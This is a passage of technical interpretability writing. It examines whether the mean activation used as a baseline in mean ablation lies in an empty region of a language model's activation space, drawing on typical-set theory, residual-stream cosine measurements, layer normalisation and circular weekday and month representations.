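The theorem about typical sets concerns long sequences of independent draws, but a mean ablation inserts one vector. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. The Gaussian example works because its coordinates are independent, so one vector can be treated as a long sequence. They argue that it is hard to extend the idea to general distributions while keeping nearly all draws close to the average surprisal. They knew of such results only for log-concave distributions and for a class of long-running random processes, neither of which covers most real data.

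The objection is right about the theorem, which doesn't cover distributions like that of the silent component above. But researchers can check for a thin shell without the theorem by recording activations and measuring how far each is from the mean. This doesn't require estimating a density or an entropy. If none of a million recorded activations comes near the mean, the mean is atypical in the plain sense of the word.

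Detection researchers have also found single-vector tests that seem to work on data that is not Gaussian. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) divides the squared slope of the log-density at a point by its curvature there. For a Gaussian with variance σ² in each direction, this ratio is ‖x‖²/(dσ²), which is close to 1 on the shell and 0 at the mean. On data from a simulated humanoid robot, the ratio stayed close to 1 for the task the model had learned, and was higher and more scattered for a different task. The raw ratios are not comparable between datasets, so *SCOPED* calibrates them against familiar data each time. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) combine the likelihood with the length of its gradient, which for a standard Gaussian is also 0 at the mean and about 64 on the shell.

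A vector can have the right length and still be abnormal. Wang, Dai and colleagues give the example of a vector that repeats two numbers whose squares add up to 2. Its squared length is exactly d, so it passes the typicality test, but independent coordinates would never form such a pattern. Rescaling a baseline to the usual length would therefore not by itself make it a normal activation.

### Density depends on the coordinates

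A density is probability per unit of volume, and a nonlinear change of coordinates stretches some volumes more than others. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) conclude from this, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, that density alone cannot reliably identify anomalies. For example, a Gaussian vector can be described by its distance from the centre and its direction instead of by its coordinates. This description contains the same information, but its density peaks on the shell and falls to zero at the centre, so the mean changes from the densest point to the least dense.

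Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it is defined by density. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable invertible transformation turns any distribution with a positive density on a convex region into a uniform one, where every point has the same density and so counts as typical. They also show that, in two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. They argue that whether a point is an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it.

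The choice between pixels and some other format is fairly arbitrary for images, but activations are different because the network works in particular coordinates. Components add their outputs in the residual stream, and later components apply matrices to the sum. Both operations keep the same form under a linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation, but not under a nonlinear one. A linear change multiplies the density by the same factor everywhere, so the 2,048-nat gap between the mean and the average draw stays the same. Stretching some directions more than others changes Euclidean distances and the effective dimension, but not Mahalanobis distance.

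Anyone who uses mean ablation has already accepted these coordinates, since the mean depends on them too. The average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, but if you average their logarithms and convert back, you get 10. If coordinates related by a nonlinear change were equally valid, the mean activation would not be well defined, because different coordinates would give different means.

### Every vector is odd in some respect

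Suppose we choose any recorded activation from the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian and measure how far each activation extends in the direction of the chosen one. The chosen activation scores 64, and the others score about 0 ± 1. It is therefore 64 standard deviations from the average on this measure, although it is an ordinary draw. If every point fails some test, the mean's failure on the test of length seems to prove little.

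More formally, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for essentially any test that reduces a vector to a single number, there are abnormal distributions on which the test does no better than guessing. They also question why the typical set should have a special status. Consider a long string of independent bits, each 1 with probability 75%. The typical strings have about 75% ones, so the all-ones string is not among them. But if you replace one typical string with the all-ones string, the set stays the same size and becomes slightly more probable, because the all-ones string is more probable than the one it replaced. So the typical set's small size and high probability don't justify leaving the all-ones string out.

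This shows that membership in a set cannot make the mean abnormal. A better reason is that the mean lacks a property that nearly all draws share. With the 100 neurons, the number that are off is nearly always between 5 and 15, but it is 0 in the all-on state. The property must be one that somebody could choose without first looking at the point, such as distance from the centre. "Extends far in the direction of this particular activation" does not qualify.

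However, length is only one of many properties, and the network may not respond to it. The mean can be abnormal for one part of a network and ordinary for another. A later component that counts how many of the 100 neurons are off would receive a value that occurs on one input in 38,000, while a component that reads only one of the neurons would receive "on", as it does on 90% of inputs.

### What the later layers receive

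Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used Mahalanobis distance on the activations of image classifiers to detect images from outside the training data. Keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images improved the detection score by more than ten percentage points on average, because many of the other directions only added noise. The useful directions differed between sets of unfamiliar images. In a separate experiment, they modeled the activations of each class as a Gaussian and gradually replaced its fitted covariance with equal variances in all directions. This worsened the fit to the familiar images but steadily improved detection. They conclude that choosing among notions of typicality can be arbitrary.

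Mahalanobis distance is particularly likely to make the mean look atypical because of directions in which the activations hardly vary. If 4,094 of 4,096 directions have a variance of one millionth and two have a variance of 1, the average squared distance from the mean is about 1 standard deviation above zero, which is the mean's own value. The average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 45 standard deviations above zero. The 45 comes almost entirely from the low-variance directions, so it is irrelevant if later layers ignore them.

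Ablation, unlike image detection, has a natural choice of weights. If a later component reads the activation a through a matrix W, its input Wa has covariance WΣWᵀ, and the effective dimension of this covariance determines how unusual the mean is for that component. An attention head in GPT-2 small reads the 768 numbers of the residual stream through matrices that each produce 64 numbers, so the effective dimension of each result is at most 64. In a Gaussian cloud, the mean's squared distance of zero is then at most 5.7 standard deviations below the average squared distance. A single neuron in an MLP reads one weighted sum, which in a Gaussian cloud follows a bell curve with the mean as its most common value.

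So if a researcher set the whole stream to its mean, each neuron in the next MLP would receive an ordinary input, but it would be abnormal for thousands of neurons to receive their average input at once. Daniels found the same pattern in his airmen. On most of the ten measurements, taken individually, about a quarter to a third of the men were average, but none was average on all ten.

Most ablations replace only one component's output while the rest of the stream varies as usual, which weakens the effect further. Suppose a component contributes a share s of the stream's total variance, and its output is independent of everything else in the stream. Replacing that output with its mean lowers the stream's expected squared distance from its mean by a fraction s. In a Gaussian stream, this is a shift of s√(PR/2) standard deviations. With an effective dimension of 4,096, ablating a component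 that contributes 1% of the variance shifts the squared distance by about 0.45 standard deviations, well within normal variation. At 10%, the shift is 4.5 standard deviations, and the later layers receive a vector closer to the mean than almost any they normally receive. With an effective dimension of 20, ablating the 10% component shifts the squared distance by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

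The same calculation applies when researchers ablate many components together, as Miller and colleagues did when they switched off every head outside the set they were testing. If the components vary independently, their shares of the variance add up, so a hundred heads that each contribute half a percent together shift the stream by about 23 standard deviations at an effective dimension of 4,096. Ablating one head at a time can thus keep the stream close to its usual shell, while ablating most of the network with the same baseline moves it far inside.

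## Where the mean falls among measured activations

Researchers often describe the activations of real language models by the average cosine similarity between random pairs. This average roughly determines the mean's length and its distance from a typical activation, but not whether the region around the mean is empty. That depends on how many directions the activations vary in. In measured models, the number of directions needed to account for nearly all of the variance ranges from two to thousands.

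### From the average cosine to the length of the mean

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Activations are anisotropic if they tend to point in similar directions. The usual measure of anisotropy is c, the average cosine similarity of randomly drawn pairs.

Let u be the direction of an activation a, meaning a divided by its length. The cosine of two activations is the dot product of their directions. For independent draws a and a′, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

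c = E[u · u′] = E[u] · E[u′] = ‖E[u]‖²

So the average cosine is the squared length of the average direction, whatever the shape of the distribution. If every activation has the same length r, the mean activation is μ = r E[u], and

‖μ‖ = r√c and E‖a − μ‖² = r² − ‖μ‖² = r²(1 − c)

The mean is √c times as long as a typical activation, and the typical (root-mean-square) distance between them is √(1−c) lengths.

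| Average cosine c | Length of the mean | Distance from the mean to a typical activation | Distance between two typical activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

At c = 0.1, the mean is short compared with a typical activation, so mean ablation moves the activation almost as far as zero ablation does. At c = 0.99, the activations form a narrow bundle far from the origin, and zero ablation moves them ten times as far as mean ablation does.

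Real lengths vary somewhat. If they vary independently of direction, with a standard deviation of w times the average length, the squared distance from the mean rises from 1 − c to 1 − c + w². With w = 0.03, the distance at c = 0.99 rises only from 0.100 to 0.104, but at c = 0.999 the w² term is nearly as large as 1 − c, and it dominates as c gets closer to 1.

### Cosines measured in the residual stream

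In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the residual streams of 21 language models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They ran the same sentences in ten languages through each model, took 10,000 tokens per language, and averaged the cosine similarity over 5,000 random pairs at every layer. In most of the model families, the average rose quickly in the first layers, stayed high through the middle of the network and dropped sharply in the last two layers. At the layer where each model's representations of the ten languages overlapped most, the average was between 0.86 and 0.99. The lowest value they report from the middle of a network is 0.57, in XGLM-4.5B.

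| Model | Average cosine | Implied length of the mean | Implied distance to a typical activation | Directions needed for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 20 of 1,024 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1,702 of 2,048 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 2 of 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 2 of 4,096 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 3,477 of 4,096 |

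The third and fourth columns use the formulas above, so they assume equal lengths. Rounding also matters when the cosine is near 1, because a cosine reported as 0.99 could correspond to any distance from 0.07 to 0.12.

The formula for the mean's length agrees with a direct measurement. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) computed both the average cosine and the ratio of the mean's length to the average activation length at every layer of three models trained on code, in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*.

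| Model | Average cosine across layers | √c | Measured length of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 |
| CodeLlama | 0.74–0.97 | 0.86–0.98 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.92–0.97 |

The cosines in this table are probably too high for single tokens, because Diera and colleagues first averaged the activations over all the tokens of each program. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, explain the effect. Suppose each token's activation is a shared mean μ plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of d directions. Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged but divides the noise variance by n, so the expected cosine between two such averages is

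c = 1 / (1 + ρ/n), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

If single tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, then ρ = 1, and averages of 100 tokens have a cosine of 0.99. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so averaging real activations removes less of the variation than this. Still, activations averaged over each program can have a cosine of 0.95 even if the cosine between single tokens is much lower, and researchers usually ablate single-token activations. The figures from Holmström and colleagues are for single tokens.

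### How many directions the stream varies in

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same average cosine, but two directions hold 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while 3,477 directions are needed to hold the same share in OPT-6.7B. In both models, the mean is close to the activations relative to their length, but this does not establish that it is close relative to their spread.

If two directions hold 98% of the variance, the effective dimension is at most about 2.1. In a Gaussian cloud, the average squared distance from the mean is then only about one standard deviation above zero, so the mean itself, at distance zero, is an ordinary point. For OPT-6.7B, the number of directions doesn't determine the effective dimension. It would be about 4 if one direction held half the variance and thousands shared the rest, but several thousand if the variance were spread evenly.

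Looking only at the two dominant directions may also miss ways in which the mean is atypical. Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the language of a text from its activations. At the layers where two directions dominated, classifiers using only those directions did no better than chance, while classifiers using only the remaining directions were right 96–99% of the time. A mean over ten languages can therefore be typical in the directions with most of the variance and still fall between languages in the others.

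Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, computed the effective dimension of activations at the last token of each prompt in ten models trained to follow instructions, after removing from each activation the direction of the token the model was about to predict. The effective dimension averaged about 4 on 40 prompts with one-word answers, such as whether 2 + 2 equals 4. On opening sentences of stories it averaged 22, at a layer about 70% of the way through the network. In a Gaussian cloud with these effective dimensions, the mean's squared distance from the center, which is zero, would be 1.4 standard deviations below average for the one-word prompts and 3.3 below for the story openings.

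Both numbers depend heavily on the reference distribution. The effective dimension of a sample is smaller than the number of points in it, so a set of under a hundred prompts cannot show an effective dimension in the thousands. More varied prompts also gave a higher figure here. The mean over a large sample of web text will probably be more unusual, relative to that sample, than the mean over 40 similar questions.

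Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, also provide some evidence about the cloud's shape. They recorded the final-layer activations of six models at the end of 1,024 passages of web text. In their simplest model, every activation has length R and is the sum of a fixed part along a shared direction and a random part perpendicular to it. If the fixed part has length Rρ, the average cosine between two activations is ρ² and the mean has length Rρ, which agrees with the formula above.

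They then fitted more detailed distributions to the directions of the real activations. They compared these by using each to predict how often an intermediate activation is closer to the final activation of another passage than to that of its own. A distribution that thins out evenly around one preferred direction was typically off by a factor of 1.2 to 4.4, depending on the model. A Gaussian with different variances in different directions, rescaled to a fixed length, was off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.4. It did better than a mixture of clusters in five of the six models, although in two of them the difference was within sampling error.

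This favours the view that activations surround their mean unevenly, spreading much further in some directions than in others. But the test is indirect, because it examines the regions between intermediate and final activations and does not check whether any activations lie near the mean.

### A thin shell around the origin

Guda also tested whether activations lie in a thin shell, using seven models and the same 40 one-word-answer prompts. At each layer, Guda divided the standard deviation of the activations' lengths by their average length. Averaged over layers, this relative width was between 0.023 and 0.036. The shell was two to three times wider than for a vector of independent Gaussian coordinates, and its relative width shrank as the number of dimensions grew, at about the rate shell theory predicts.

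These lengths are distances from the origin, but a mean is atypical when the activations form a shell around the mean itself. If the mean is far from the origin, the lengths can fall in a narrow range without such a shell. Suppose the mean has length 100 and the activations vary in only two directions, one of them along the mean, with a standard deviation of 3 in each. Their lengths are then about 100 ± 3, a relative width of 0.03, which is in the middle of Guda's range. But 22% of the activations lie within half the typical distance of the mean, and the activations are densest there. Guda's figures fit this explanation, because the prompts that gave the narrow range of lengths have an effective dimension of about 4.

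The mean's length does not distinguish it from real activations if the average cosine c between activations is high. At c = 0.99, the mean is only 0.5% shorter than a typical activation, well inside the 2–4% spread of activation lengths. At c = 0.86, it is 7% shorter, or two to three standard deviations. Its length would clearly distinguish it only at cosines around 0.5, where it is 29% shorter. To find out whether the mean lies in an empty region, a researcher has to subtract it from every activation and measure the lengths of the differences.

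The prompts in this test also shared a format and asked for the same kind of answer, and Guda measured only the last token of each. Activations from a mixed sample of tokens in ordinary text would therefore probably vary more in length.

### Massive activations

A few coordinates of the residual stream can be far larger than the rest. Guda cites a 2024 finding by Sun and colleagues that these "massive activations" account for a disproportionate share of an activation's length. They add little to the variance because they stay roughly constant from input to input.

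A single coordinate of this kind can produce a very high average cosine even when the mean is far from typical. Suppose one coordinate of 4,096 is always 100, and the others are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation 0.16. The average cosine is 0.99, because every activation points almost exactly along the constant coordinate. But in the other 4,095 coordinates, the mean is at the centre of the Gaussian. Its squared distance from the centre is zero, which is 45 standard deviations below the average for the activations.

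The example also shows why the choice of baseline matters so much for these coordinates. Replacing the constant coordinate with its mean changes nothing, since it always has that value, but replacing it with zero moves the activation by 100, about ten times the typical distance between an activation and the mean.

This argument needs the coordinate to be constant over the whole reference distribution. If it is huge only at certain tokens, the mean can be far from the activation at every token. Suppose one token in 50 has an activation 50 times as long as the others, and all the activations point in nearly the same direction. The mean is then about twice as long as an ordinary activation, although the average cosine is close to 1. Nearly all the variance lies along a single direction, so the effective dimension is about 1, which would normally suggest that the mean is typical. If ordinary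 activations differ from one another by about 10% of their length, the mean is about ten times as far from them as they are from one another.

A few such tokens could explain why Holmström and colleagues found two directions dominating the variance in so many models. If so, the equal-length formulas would give the wrong position for the mean in those models. A histogram of activation lengths would show the outliers, and a researcher could then average the outliers and the other tokens separately.

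### What layer normalisation changes

Most transformers rescale the residual stream each time a component reads it, a step called layer normalisation. In a common version, the component receives

√d · a / ‖a‖

multiplied by learned weights, one for each coordinate. The version in GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates first and adds a learned constant at the end. In both cases the reading component receives a vector of standard size, so the overall length of the stream is lost. This may be one reason why networks develop a large mean. If the stream had no constant part, a weak signal 0.5v and a strong signal 5v would look identical after normalisation, whereas adding the same large vector to both keeps them distinguishable.

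If a researcher replaces the whole stream with its mean, normalisation rescales the mean to the usual length. The scaling factor is 1/√c times the one for an ordinary activation, which is 3.2 times at c = 0.1, 1.4 times at c = 0.5 and 1.005 times at c = 0.99. Later components therefore never receive an unusually short vector, and the mean that outliers made twice too long also returns to the usual length.

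Normalisation moves the mean onto the sphere where the real activations are, but its direction can still be unusual. The average cosine between the mean and an activation is √c, which corresponds to an angle of about 72° at c = 0.1, 45° at c = 0.5 and 6° at c = 0.99. If the activations vary in many directions, nearly all of them lie close to that angle from the mean, so they form a ring around it with hardly any near the centre.

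Mean-ablating one component also enlarges the contributions of the others. Removing the component's variation makes the stream shorter on average, so the next normalisation scales up everything else in it. Suppose the component contributes 10% of the stream's variance, independently of the rest. At c = 0.5, mean ablation reduces the squared length by 5% and enlarges the other components' contributions by about 2.6%. At c = 0.99, it enlarges them by only 0.05%. Setting a massive coordinate to zero has a much larger effect. In the example with one constant coordinate of 100, it reduces the length from 100.5 to about 10, so normalisation makes the other coordinates roughly ten times larger than later components normally receive.

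### Attention heads and neurons

The residual stream can have a high average cosine even when the components that write to it have low ones. Suppose 100 components each add a vector with a mean of length 1, all in the same direction, and a typical deviation of length 3, independent of the others. Each component's output has an average cosine of about 0.1. When the outputs are summed, the means add up to a length of 100 and the deviations to only about 30, so the sum has an average cosine of 0.92. The stream's mean is then close to the actual streams, relative to their length, while each component's mean is only about a third as long as its typical output. If the 100 means pointed in unrelated directions instead, the stream's average cosine would also be about 0.1.

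This matters because researchers usually ablate single heads or neurons, and for a head with a cosine of 0.1 the mean is hardly closer to the typical output than zero is. A head's size limits how unusual its mean can be. In GPT-2 small, each head builds its output from 64 numbers, so if that output is Gaussian, the limit is 5.7 standard deviations, the same as for what a head reads from a Gaussian cloud. Guda cites 2025 evidence that the outputs of attention layers are concentrated in relatively few directions, so the real figure may be much lower.

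The cosine is almost useless for a single neuron. Two numbers have a cosine of 1 if their signs match and −1 if they differ, so a neuron that is always positive has an average cosine of 1 however much it varies. The formulas above also assume equal lengths, and a neuron that outputs 0.01 on most inputs and 10 on a few badly violates that assumption. The thin-shell argument doesn't apply to single numbers either. A neuron's mean is atypical only if its values are skewed or leave a gap around the mean, as when they form two separate peaks.

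### A cosine check that the mean cannot fail

Some researchers check directly whether an ablation pushes the network outside its normal range. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. They found that information about confidence accumulates in the residual stream at the line break right after the answer. In one experiment, they replaced the stream at that point with its mean over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which partly disrupted the ratings. In another, they steered the model by adding a vector that raises or lowers the reported confidence.

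They then compared the changed activations with the originals, and measured how much unaltered activations from different trials differ from each other. These are the results for layer 25.

| Comparison | Cosine | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Original and mean replacement | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Original and weaker steering | 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Original and stronger steering | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
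| Middle 90% of natural pairs | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all their interventions stayed within the natural variation between trials. The mean replacement does fall within both ranges, but this is weak evidence that it is a normal activation. If a set of activations has an average pairwise cosine of c, their average cosine with their own mean is about √c, which is larger than c when c is between 0 and 1. At c = 0.1, for example, it is about 0.32. The mean will therefore look more normal than a real activation from another trial on any cosine check of this kind, even if no activation is close to it.

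The check is informative for steering, and the stronger steering fails it. Its cosines of 0.992 to 0.994 are below the natural range, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The gap is meaningful but looks small because all the cosines are close to 1. The natural range of length ratios implies that lengths vary by about 4%. If natural pairs have an average cosine of about 0.999, two unaltered activations typically differ by 7–8% of their length. The stronger steering adds a vector equal to 15% of the length, about twice that difference.

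The cosines also do not predict which replacements change the model's output. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the stream with its mean at the next token, the cosine was again 0.999, but the confidence ratings did not change.

They warn against reading the mean of high- and low-confidence activations as a state of medium confidence. They compare it to averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which would not produce "mediocre". This is only an analogy, and their steering results give some reason to doubt it. Adding the difference between the high- and low-confidence means gradually raised or lowered the reported confidence, and the mean they used as a baseline lies roughly halfway between those two means.

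A more useful check would subtract the mean from the activations before comparing them. The replacement then becomes the zero vector, and the researcher can see whether any real activations are close to zero.

### A generative model of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tried to learn the whole distribution of activations, which cosines and lengths each summarise in one number. They trained diffusion models on residual-stream activations from the middle layer of Meta's 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models as these processed web text, using a billion activations for each diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from examples, and can then generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps.

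To test the result, Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of one set, and μ₂ and Σ₂ are those of the other. For the larger Llama model, the distance between generated and real activations was 5.93, while two sets of real activations were 2.60 apart. For the smaller model, the distances were 0.53 and 0.22. So the generated activations are close to the real ones, but more than twice as far from them as a second real sample is.

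The Fréchet distance also compares only means and covariances, so it is zero between the neuron that swings between +3 and −3 and a bell-curve neuron with the same mean and variance. A low score is therefore no evidence that the model has learned whether the region around the mean is empty. Luo and colleagues also plotted generated and real activations along the two directions of greatest variance. The two sets overlapped closely, but a plot of two directions out of 4,096 can miss a gap in the others.

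Another of their tests is more sensitive to how the network uses an activation. They mixed each real activation with noise in equal parts, used the diffusion model to denoise it, and put the result back into the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Llama's prediction error rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a more common tool that reconstructs each activation from a small number of learned features.

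Luo and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's error on an activation could serve to flag unusual ones, but they leave this for future work. A test that flagged only large errors would probably miss the mean. Before training, they rescale every coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1, so the mean activation becomes the zero vector. At each noise level, the model receives a mixture of an activation z and random noise ε, and has to predict ε − z. Suppose the rescaled activations follow a standard Gaussian. Then z and ε have the same distribution, and if the mixture is half and half, the best prediction is zero. The expected squared error per coordinate is

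1 + ‖z‖²/d

This is about 2 for an ordinary activation and exactly 1 for the mean, which therefore has the lowest error of any point. As with density, a test would flag the mean only if it also flagged values that are too low. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, so the error at the mean could differ from this. A researcher with the trained model could check by feeding it the zero vector and comparing the error with the whole range for real activations.

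## Activations that form groups or curves

A Gaussian cloud leaves the region around its mean empty only if it varies in many directions. Activations that form separate groups or follow a curve can leave a gap around the mean in just one or two dimensions, as the L-shaped set of one-spike neurons did. Language models have such gaps, and researchers have pushed a model's activation into one and recorded the model's output. Averaging each group separately moves the replacement activation out of the gap but has drawbacks.

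### Two groups and the space between them

Suppose a component's activations vary along a single line and come from two equally common Gaussian groups, centred at +m and −m, each with standard deviation σ. The mean is 0. Relative to the density at a peak, the density at the mean is about

2·exp(−m²/2σ²)

The factor of 2 appears because both groups contribute to the density at 0, while only one contributes noticeably at each peak. The density at 0 is 27% of the peak density at m = 2σ and 2% at m = 3σ. If m is at most σ, the groups merge into a single peak at 0, so the mean is the densest point.

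The mean falls in the gap between the groups only if they are similar in size. If the group centres are 6σ apart and one group contains 90% of the inputs, the mean is 0.6σ from the centre of that group, where activations are common. Kumaran and colleagues used a balanced set of prompts, which puts the mean halfway between the two conditions.

If we add 999 dimensions of independent Gaussian noise, each with standard deviation σ, and keep m = 3σ, the typical distance from an activation to the overall mean is √1009 σ, or 31.76σ. The typical distance to the mean of its own group is √1000 σ, or 31.62σ. These distances vary by about 0.7σ across activations, so the 0.14σ difference is far too small to show that the overall mean lies in a gap and the group mean lies at the centre of a group.

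Gaps and thin shells are therefore separate problems. With 1,000 dimensions, practically no activation comes within 28σ of the overall mean or a group's mean, so both are surrounded by a shell, but only the overall mean is also in the gap between the groups. On the original line, the overall mean is in a gap and there is no shell.

The gap between the groups is visible only along the right direction. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the line between the groups, so their centres appear only about 0.1σ either side of the middle, and a histogram along it shows one peak. In this example the right direction is easy to find because it has ten times the variance of any other. In a real model, directions with more variance may hide it, as they hid which language a text was in for some of the models that Holmström and colleagues studied.

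### Weekdays on a circle

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius r. Their mean is the centre, at distance r from every day. Neighbouring days are 2r·sin(π/7), or 0.87r, apart, so Monday is closer to Tuesday than to the mean. The same holds for neighbours on any circle with more than six evenly spaced points, and for twelve months they are only 0.52r apart. In a Gaussian cloud with many dimensions, by contrast, each activation is closer to the mean than to other activations.

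Real models have circles like this. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped similar features of sparse autoencoders and plotted the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles. GPT-2 also has a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

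Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles to calculate. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of a starting day and a duration of one to seven days, and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has these circles but got only 8 and 10 right. At the token for the starting day or month, they moved the activation's position on the circle to that of a different day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer scores almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt with the other starting day.

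Averaging everything outside the circle did little harm, which supports using the mean for directions that don't matter to the task. However, the prompts differ only in a day and a number, so there was little variation to lose. As a baseline, Engels and colleagues also replaced the whole activation with its average over the task. Each day is the starting day in seven of the 49 prompts, so this average lies close to the centre of the circle, in the gap.

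They also mapped how Mistral responds to positions that real prompts never produce. They set the circle's two coordinates to a grid of points, from the centre out to twice the radius, and recorded the highest-scoring answer at each. They concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day. The centre has no angle, so if the answer depends on angle alone, the regions for all seven answers meet there, and a tiny shift in any direction is enough to change the highest-scoring answer. After a mean ablation at this point, the answer would depend on small accidents, such as how evenly the seven days are spaced, and the model would not have a neutral "no particular day".

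Some activations lie between the seven points, but most known examples are on the rim. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The circle's radius also grows along a separate direction that Engels and colleagues interpret as intensity, so they describe the overall shape as a cone. Weak weekday activations near the cone's tip are close to its axis. But the mean of seven strong activations lies on the axis at their own height, and the cone's surface at that height is a distance r away, so the weak activations don't fill the gap around the mean.

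### Moving an activation through the gap

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what a model outputs when its activation is inside the circle. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the residual stream at layer 28 on the last token. They averaged the activations for each of the seven correct answers and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the model's activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the output probabilities over 16 prompts.

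Along the curve, the probability moved from each day to the next, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more total probability than any single day. Goodfire, the AI research company where several of the researchers work, describes the same effect in its plain-language account, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, as noisy output in which the predicted tokens are not days of the week.

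To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve, through the output distributions that the model produces without intervention. The distance between two distributions p and q was

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 if they are identical. The sum inside the logarithm is their overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. The "energy" of a path adds up, over its 50 points, the distance from each output to the nearest point on the curve of natural outputs. The experiment also covered months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Letters and ages lie on an open curve instead of a circle.

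| Task | Energy, straight path | Energy, curved path | Average overlap, straight path | Average overlap, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The overlap columns show each energy divided by 50, with the logarithm undone. Straight paths had 2.6 to 3 times the energy of curved ones, but for weekdays and months, outputs along even the straight path were close to natural ones on average.

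That average probably understates the problem at the centre, because most straight paths don't go near it. The midpoint of a path is 0.90r from the centre for neighbouring days, 0.62r for days two apart, and 0.22r for days three apart, such as Tuesday and Friday. Only the paths between days three apart come close to the centre. They are a third of all the weekday paths, and each spends only part of its length there.

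The comparison also has a confound. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation on the straight path, including everything specific to the prompt, but on the curved path they changed only the 64 directions with the most variance. Some of the extra energy on the straight path may therefore come from overwriting the other directions.

A reverse experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers chose a sequence of natural outputs between two days and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line, could change the activations along only 32 directions, and moved towards the curve. On a measure of closeness to the curve where 1 is a perfect match, the resulting weekday paths scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For months the scores were 0.75 and 0.32.

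Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a simulated car that rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. The network's activations follow a curve as the car changes position. When they moved an activation in a straight line between two positions, the decoded pictures showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to the end position. When they moved the activation along the curve instead, the car rolled smoothly up the hill.

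Wurgaft and colleagues made the larger Llama 3.1 70B less certain about the day by asking about longer durations, in four ranges from 1–5 to 16–20 days. The averages for each range formed a separate circle, and together the concentric circles resembled a curved cylinder. Moving along any of the circles for the three shortest ranges still took the output through the days in order, with probabilities more spread out for longer durations. So an uncertain activation in this model lies on a circle rather than at the centre, and still favours some days over others. But if the reference distribution mixes easy and hard questions, the interior of the outermost circle is not entirely empty.

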